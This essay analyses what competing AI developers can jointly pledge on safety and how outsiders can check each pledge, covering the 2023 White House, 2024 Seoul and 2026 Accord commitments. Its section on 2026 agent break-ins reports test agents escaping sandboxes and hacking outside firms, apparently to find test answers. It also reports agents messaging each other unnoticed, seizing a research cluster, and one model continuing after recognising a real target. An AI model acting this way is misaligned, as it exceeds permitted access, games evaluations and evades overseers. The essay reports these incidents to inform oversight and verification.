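# What competing AI developers can jointly commit to, and how each commitment is checked

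## What a joint commitment is and what it takes to check one

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, staff, computing power and investors, but since 2023 they have also signed several of the same safety promises. A joint commitment is a pledge that two or more competing developers make in the same terms, to each other, to the public or to a government. In an early example from July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought it notable that the text explicitly targeted frontier models, meaning the most powerful general-purpose ones.

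Many joint commitments concern mitigations, which are measures that lower the chance or the harm of a risk. Examples are securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and monitoring what a model does while it runs. Six US companies signed a recent commitment of this kind, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they have since set for hiring an external auditor and convening a board committee. Companies can also pledge support for regulation, by endorsing the same bill or asking a legislature for the same rule, or issue a shared warning to governments that a risk requires action. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 2026, comes close to a shared warning, but individual employees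 and executives of rival companies signed it, not the companies themselves.

Outsiders can check some commitments far more easily than others. A warning is complete once it is published, and anyone can read it. Endorsing a bill is also public, though a company may privately lobby for weaker text. Mitigations are the hardest to check because they happen on a company's own servers.

AI developers seek joint commitments partly because a company that adopts a safeguard alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes security work that came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and a competitor that skips such work can ship its next model sooner. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down on its own, and that the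 developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds all of them to the same rules at the same time. A company also has a stake in its rivals' accidents. After three developers disclosed security failures in the summer of 2026, the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said that customers were losing trust in frontier models generally. A less flattering motive is to limit competition, since rivals that agree on how fast to move may also be agreeing to compete less, which raises questions under competition law.

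### Unilateral, if-then and conditional commitments

A unilateral commitment binds one company whatever the others do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks company promises at AI Lab Watch, argues that a lab that identifies a good action should take it, announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate it, partly because this can lead other labs to follow. This approach works for measures that require little sacrifice, but it works badly when the first lab to act must sacrifice a lot and the measure achieves little until every lab has taken it.

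If-then commitments address a different problem, disagreement about how soon the danger will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. A company commits to having mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both sign, because the second person expects to pay for little more than testing.

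Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if", or tripwire capability, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 per cent, and he has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the company may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

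Establishing whether a model has reached the tripwire is hard. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would test whether novices given the model and basic equipment could build and release a weapon. Researchers can use laboratory tasks with harmless materials instead, but those are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 posed strictly easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails the easy task is unlikely to manage the real one, although better prompting or further training can bring out abilities that the testers missed. A model that passes may still be far from the tripwire, but a company can act at that point anyway to leave a buffer. Someone checking an if-then commitment therefore has to judge the quality of the tests as well as read the results.

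A company's own model triggers its if-then commitment. What Karnofsky calls an escape clause lets the company stop adhering if a developer outside the commitment is close to building more capable models. In Stein-Perlman's conditional commitment, the trigger is assurance about what rivals will do. When a step would be good for all frontier labs to take but burdensome and ineffective for one alone, he proposes that each lab promise to take it once it has assurance that all the others will, and explain how it could get that assurance.

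When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, an if-then commitment with an escape clause still binds a lab, but a conditional commitment does not bind it yet. The second half of Stein-Perlman's proposal, which is to name the evidence the lab would accept, is therefore the important half. A lab that says "we will if they will" without naming that evidence has promised very little, and six labs that all say this could remain unbound indefinitely.

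### When a promise holds: an illustration

Suppose two labs each decide whether to adopt a costly safeguard. The numbers below are invented to show the logic. A higher number is better for the lab, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. Each cell gives Lab A's result first, then Lab B's.

| | Lab B adopts | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A adopts | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Lab A does not | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

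If B adopts the safeguard, A gets 8 by adopting it and 10 by leaving it out. If B leaves it out, A gets 2 by adopting it and 4 by leaving it out. Either way, A gets 2 more by leaving it out. B is in the same position, so both leave it out and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both adopted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not change the outcome, because even a lab that is certain the other will keep its word gets 10 by leaving the safeguard out and only 8 by adopting it.

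Detection and a penalty do change it. Let p be the probability that someone detects a breach, and L the loss that the breaker then suffers, whether as a fine, lost customers or public disgrace. Breaking the pledge while the other lab keeps it is now worth 10 − pL on average, and the pledge holds when

10 − pL ≤ 8, that is, when pL ≥ 2.

With a loss of 5, the probability of detection must be at least 0.4. With a loss of 20, one chance in ten is enough. With a loss below 2, even certain detection fails. (In this example the same threshold applies when the other lab cheats, since A then compares 4 − pL with 2. Above it, each lab does best to comply whatever it expects of its rival. Other numbers would give two different thresholds.)

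The 10 might instead be a 7, with the other payoffs unchanged, if the lone non-adopter risks an accident that would cost it more than the extra customers bring in. A would then adopt if B does, because 8 is better than 7, and stay out if B does not, because 4 is better than 2. Both adopting and neither adopting are stable outcomes. Neither lab has a reason to cheat once both adopt, so they need no penalty. A conditional commitment suits this situation, because A only needs enough confidence that B will adopt. If A puts the chance that B adopts at q, adopting is worth 8q + 2(1 − q) and not adopting is worth 7q + 4(1 − q), so adopting is better once q exceeds two-thirds.

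Coordination gets harder as the number of labs grows. If a safeguard is worthwhile for a lab only when all five of its rivals adopt it, and the rivals decide independently, then each rival must be about 92 per cent likely to adopt it for there to be a two-thirds chance that they all do. This is a reason to want a common signing date, or a third party that can confirm every lab has joined.

### Could a few company heads simply agree?

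Much of the disagreement over joint commitments is about which version of the example is closer to the truth. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are among the people racing to build more dangerous AI while saying that it poses a huge risk to humanity. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them is a Diplomacy world team champion. If the four talked it over and decided that they wanted a mutual pause, she asks, would they really fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out the verification and policing?

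Grace concedes that the leader of China is one of those other people. She responds by asking what exactly stands in the way: whether the chief executives cannot reach him, whether he is beyond incentives, or whether they have nothing he wants. Her short essay consists largely of such questions and offers no mechanism. She treats verification as a detail, but in the first version of the example everything depends on it. Still, she usefully puts the burden of proof on the chief executives. If they believe what they say about extinction, winning the race alone should look much worse to them than 10. A related post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, is more sharply critical, calling their certainty that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief".

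One answer from critics of Grace's argument is that investors and parent companies let Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run their laboratories on the understanding that the laboratories keep making progress, so a chief executive who stopped might lose the job. Musk owns more of what he controls, but he too needs capital from people who expect growth. Another answer is that the professed fear may be partly salesmanship, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful.

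Another objection is that the fear, even if sincere, could lead developers to race rather than cooperate. A developer that trusts its own methods more than a rival's may think it safest to finish first. Or suppose a leader can choose between a guaranteed half share of the future and a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of getting all of it, a 49 per cent chance that the rival gets it, and a 2 per cent chance that everyone dies. The gamble looks better to a leader who values the whole future a little more than twice as much as half of it.

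I think these objections leave the 10 roughly where it was, for strong leaders and weak ones alike. The borrowed-power point is the hardest to answer because it does not depend on anyone's psychology. A possible remedy, which Grace does not discuss, is for competitors to slow down together and verifiably, because investors would then have less reason to punish any one company for slowing.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

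In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions by themselves. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

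In a later account, OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and describes earlier signs of trouble. The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 12 May one of them left a first message for others on an internal software server. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages, as well as forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on that server in early July did not understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. The company says the version of this monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running then.

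Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in all, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left an internet connection open while telling the models there was none, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as their developers intend. That distinction is partly fair, but Anthropic also reports that one model recognised its target was real and continued.

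Meta next confirmed, on 6 August after a press report, that one of its models had exploited a security weakness when Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Google confirmed its incident later. According to a report that Willison (2026) quotes, Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

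Most of the joint commitments of 2026 followed these disclosures, and OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared one week after OpenAI's announcement. The Accord's signatories have agreed to announce controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in White House wording quoted by CNA. Such unexpected access is a fair description of what happened in July. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also describes rogue agents as background to the "Paris call", in which ten AI companies and six governments endorsed independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed sources who say the three companies are also planning a standards body. The break-ins were probably not the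 only cause of these commitments, since the July statement emphasizes AI systems that design their own successors, a worry that Anthropic had raised in June.

### Four questions for every case

The result in the worked example depended on p, the chance of detection, and L, the penalty. Nobody can put numbers on them for a real pledge, but we can ask four questions about what they depend on. The first three concern p, and the last concerns L.

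Outsiders can see a published policy or a product launch, but they cannot see whether a company monitors its internal tests unless it opens its records. The victims of a failure may not notice it either. Hugging Face did, but of the three organisations that Claude models entered, the two that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing. Inside OpenAI, staff saw the signs in May, but the people who needed to know did not understand them until July. A pledge "to monitor" is therefore much harder to check than a pledge to keep logs of every test run and let a named outsider read them.

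Sometimes nobody checks whether companies keep their commitments. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, Stein-Perlman wrote of the 2024 pledges that people paid almost no attention to what the companies' safety policies said or whether the companies followed them. Having a policy seemed to be enough. In July 2026 Anthropic checked because a rival had just admitted a problem. Disclosure was useful in that case, but it doesn't amount to a system of checking. Possible checkers include the company's own board, an auditor paid by the company, an independent research group, a government institute and rival companies. They differ in how much they would lose by reporting bad news.

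What a check can establish depends on the access reviewers are given. OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and they published 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. By OpenAI's own timeline, that window leaves out the first messages between agents, the warning signs that staff saw in May, and the days up to 19 July in which agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. However good their work was within those limits, the reviewers could not have determined whether the company reacted properly to what it knew, which is the question that matters most for a commitment. Anthropic said that it was discussing a METR review with access to all the transcripts and some access to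 the models.

Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments had little outside oversight or enforcement, and that in the long run they would need both qualified auditors and regulation. BetaKit says it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the Paris call. Without a legal penalty, a company that breaks a commitment risks only embarrassment, lost business and the reaction of the other signatories. That reaction can deter a breach. If the discovery of a breach leads the other lab in the example to drop the safeguard too, the lab that broke the pledge gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later period in which both go without it. With two such periods ahead, L is 8 and a detection probability of one in four is enough. The threat is weaker if a company believes the race will end soon, because it then expects few later periods in which to lose anything. Carrying out the threat also removes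 the safeguard that the pledge was meant to secure.

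## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges

AI developers made their first large joint commitment in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The second large commitment came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had made a narrower and more demanding promise about severe risks. xAI signed the Seoul pledge but not the White House one. Neither pledge carried a legal penalty.

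In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promise to:

1. red-team their models before major releases, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, with outside experts taking part;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
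5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that users can recognise them, with a hidden watermark or a record of where the content came from;
6. publish reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as the one to publish a report on each major new model. The security promise opens with the vague verb "invest", but it also specifies limits on who can access the model weights and a programme for detecting insider threats. The seventh promise is the vaguest. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, which almost any company could claim to have done.

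The model-specific promises also left out many models. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), they applied in July 2023 only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market, and from September to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under either wording, a company could release a cheaper model slightly weaker than its best one without red-teaming it or reporting on it, and still keep its promises. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

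At Seoul the companies reaffirmed most of this list and added an if-then commitment. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

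Each company decides for itself when that commitment applies. It sets the thresholds, with outside input, assesses its own model against them and judges whether its mitigations are good enough. It may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so it could comply by saying that they do not. It may change its approach as the science develops, provided it publicly explains why.

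### Who is in a position to check

Anyone can check whether a framework or model report exists and read what it contains. Rewards for reporting flaws are also easy to check, because companies have to publicize them to attract reports. Watermarks are nearly as easy to check, since anyone with the right detection tool can test a company's images.

Red-teaming and information sharing need a partner with access. An outside tester knows whether the company provided a model, which version it was and how long the testing lasted, but may not know whether the company fixed the problems found or released the version that was tested. A government institute knows what information it has received, but the public usually does not. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary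 safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. The institute could see this at once but had no power to do anything about it. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the government to be able to compel access and block unsafe releases. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that they called testing without such powers "meaningless".

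Only insiders can routinely check how well a developer secures its model weights. Outsiders probably won't learn that the security was inadequate until the weights turn up somewhere else. Internal red-teaming and how the developer divides computing power between safety research and products are just as hidden from outsiders.

Some parts of the main Seoul promise are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published thresholds and when it deploys a model, but only someone with access can judge whether that model had crossed a threshold. If the company keeps developing a dangerous model without releasing it, nobody outside may know. Stopping development is also the part of the promise likely to cost the company the most.

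### How the companies scored on the White House pledges

In a peer-reviewed study, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House pledges. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledges' wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

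The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent. The other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

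The table sets some of the results beside the people who could check each item.

| Promised measure | Who can check it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Anyone | 100% |
| Report what a model should not be used for | Anyone | 94% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Anyone with a detection tool | 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Anyone | 34% |
| Red-team for every type of risk listed | The testers | 13% |
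| Share non-public information with the government | The government | 13% |
| Protect model weights | Insiders | 17% |

The watermarking figure covers only the eight companies that made audio or image models. The others received the points automatically, which raises the average for all 16 to 92 per cent, but watermarking is the best-kept promise either way. Weight security is the worst-kept of the eight. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats. (The results section of Wang and colleagues' conference paper gives the average for weight security as 22.9 per cent, while the abstract gives 17. The higher figure cannot be right. None of the remaining five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can be at most 21 per cent.)

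A zero in the table means that no adequate public evidence was found that a company had kept its promise. The scoring would therefore produce much the same pattern, with higher scores for promises that outsiders can see being kept, even if every company had kept every promise. A developer with excellent security that it never describes scores the same as a developer with none, and it may have a good reason for its silence, since describing defences in detail can help an attacker. The 17 per cent for weight security therefore reflects how little outsiders know about that security much more than how good it is.

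The 34 per cent score for rewards is more damaging, because a reward scheme has to be public to work. Half the companies scored zero. If a careful search finds no sign of a scheme, there probably isn't one, or at least not one that works.

High scores can also mislead, because companies got credit for a minimum step even when their other conduct pointed the other way. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show that a company acted because it had promised to. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but according to the paper, companies have a commercial incentive to do this anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged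 about 45 per cent. The paper suggests that the first group's existing practices may have fitted the promises better.

They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that each company publish a report on what it did for each promise, for instance six months after signing. This would help most with the items in the middle of the table, where a tester or a government could contradict a false report. For weight security, it would give outsiders only the company's own word.

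### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Seoul pledge was easier to score, at least at first, because signatories had promised to publish a document by a set date. There were 20 signatories by the time of the French summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February 2025. The newcomers were Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

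According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 11 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by mid-March 2025, about a month after the deadline. One of the 11 was still marked as a draft. Nvidia published one by the end of the month. In December 2025 METR still counted 12, ten from the original 16 signatories plus those from Magic and Nvidia. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight of the 20 as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

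The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, read the pledge more strictly and judged in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, had missed at least one component.

The count of twelve is from the end of 2025, and there is little sign of newcomers since. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks, which could mean that its framework is bad or that it has none. The existing frameworks have changed much more than their number. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Anyone checking whether Anthropic has followed its policy first has to know which version was in force at the time.

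According to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all 12 frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine specify how often the company will test its models. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which can otherwise make a dangerous model look harmless.

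Fewer frameworks cover the most demanding parts of the Seoul pledge. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. By METR's count, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the whole main promise into a framework. METR recorded only whether each element was present.

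Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. However, anyone can check the reviewers' conclusion by comparing the companies' old policies with the new ones.

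It is less clear whether these companies broke the Seoul pledge. The promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for when a rival continues to do so. But the companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and a company could argue that it has done so.

### Where the thresholds stay vague

A threshold is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when a model has crossed it. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's policy refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more precise in one respect, because it compares a model's help to a novice with the tools available in 2021, but the help still has to be "meaningful".

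Suppose an experiment found that novices completed a relevant laboratory task 3 per cent of the time without a model and 8 per cent of the time with it. Consistent with the policy, one evaluator could call this significant because the rate more than doubled, while another could object that 92 per cent still failed. Karnofsky's suggestion of a 10 per cent chance of success would at least make clear what they disagreed about, although they would still have to estimate that chance.

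Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this problem throughout the industry. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. For large steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

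Several companies also measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. If a company counts only the danger its new model adds to what is already on the market, each release raises the baseline for the next. Total risk could therefore keep rising even if every company followed its own policy.

Nuclear power is arguably a harsh standard for a field this young, and Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural at this stage. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, which makes the low scores harder to excuse. The researchers also found revisions that weakened a framework without clear justification. This matters because the Seoul pledge lets companies change their approach only if they give public reasons, one of the few parts of the pledge that anyone can check by comparing two versions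 of a document. The scores measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

Putting a number in a promise is not enough to make it checkable. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and publicly promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Only one company made this promise, but it is a useful test because it sounds much more exact than anything in the joint pledges.

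OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of the sources said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A team that had received 2 per cent after a year would have had a tenth of what it was due on the first reading, two-fifths on the second and all of it on the third. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to the short summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for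 AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that second-hand figure is right, OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping its promise until it dissolved the team. Even afterwards, it could have said that the promise was to the research rather than to one group of staff.

To make the pledge checkable, OpenAI would have had to state the total in processor-hours, a yearly schedule and a definition of the research that counted, and then let someone outside the company read the usage records. All of that would have fitted on a page. The people who did know the figures were employees, and Kahn notes that those who left had to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity for criticising the company. (Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing it.)

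### Did the pledges change anything?

The record so far gives sceptics ample grounds to argue that companies pledge only what they already planned to do and take credit for it. The companies that scored best may already have been doing most of what they pledged. Ten months after the Seoul deadline, eight signatories still had no full safety framework, and they faced few consequences.

The timing of the frameworks is the best evidence that the Seoul pledge led companies to publish them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, before the summit, so the pledge did not create the idea. But METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by the end of March 2025 there were twelve. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so at least seven appeared in the first three months of that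 year, on either side of the deadline. Ordinary business reasons don't explain why companies as different as G42, Cohere and Amazon would all publish policies on severe AI risk at about the same time. It is much harder to find a case in which a threshold made a company hold back a model it would otherwise have released, and a published policy is much less useful if that never happens.

Governments have since adopted some of the companies' commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, including their approach to thresholds, and to comply with it. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must define measurable levels of risk. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording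 such as "may consider" made the voluntary frameworks hard to check, and it now also protects developers from fines because it leaves them very little to violate.

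## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.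 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul pledge. Unlike that pledge, the Accord contains no risk thresholds and no duty to hold back a model. Its four layers of "controls and audits" do add checking, because each company must work with an outside assessor, which was optional under the Seoul pledge.

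### Internal controls and the team that checks them

In the first layer, each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

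To know that such controls exist, an outsider would need a list of them and the share of the company's model runs that each one covers. Drills are a better test of whether the controls work than reading a sample of records. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of picking any of the six intrusions, and would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance. If testers stage 60 break-outs and the monitoring catches all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty break-outs of that kind. Real break-outs may look different from the staged ones.

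"Robust" has no agreed meaning, so almost any controls could qualify. "Ensure" is much stronger, because on a literal reading a single intrusion breaks the promise. The monitoring clause may also have a gap, because it covers training and deployment, and a company could argue that a test is neither. The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing models. The clause about hacking is not limited to training and deployment.

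The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. Many developers already have safety teams, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Fewer have teams that check the controls. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. Only six of the 12 are outside the Accord, so at least one of those seven must be a signatory.

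A company can prove that it has a team by naming the person in charge, but it is harder to show that the team has any power. An outsider would want to know whom the team reports to, whether it can stop a training run, and when the company found and fixed each problem. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives were free to ignore those warnings. The Accord says that companies will "empower" the team, but not what the team may do if executives disagree with it.

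### The external auditor

In the third layer, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so this test holds it only to its own standard. For instance, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover the tests in which its agents escaped. An auditor who asked only whether the monitoring operated as intended could truthfully have answered yes. To catch the problem, the auditor would have had to ask whether the monitoring covered enough, which requires a standard from outside the company.

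The Accord has no such standard. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one was assessed far less rigorously than the other. She describes a firm that helped design a developer's controls, agrees to examine a narrow part of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers might take that report as an endorsement of the whole system.

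Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, acknowledges this interest and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai and A-LIGN may still be right, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and without minimum rules an auditor can win the contract by asking fewer questions.

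The words "auditor or evaluator" also cover two different professions. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and the evidence behind them. Desai thinks an assessment needs both, but a company could comply by hiring either. She welcomes a recent joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

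The Accord also does not specify whether the auditor may read training logs, question staff or test models that the company uses only internally. Evaluators with lasting access to a company's systems and staff could assess it more easily, but the Accord does not require signatories to admit them or to publish the auditor's report. Outsiders could learn much from the audit only if the company disclosed at least the auditor's name, the questions asked, the systems left out, the main findings and any other business it has with the auditor.

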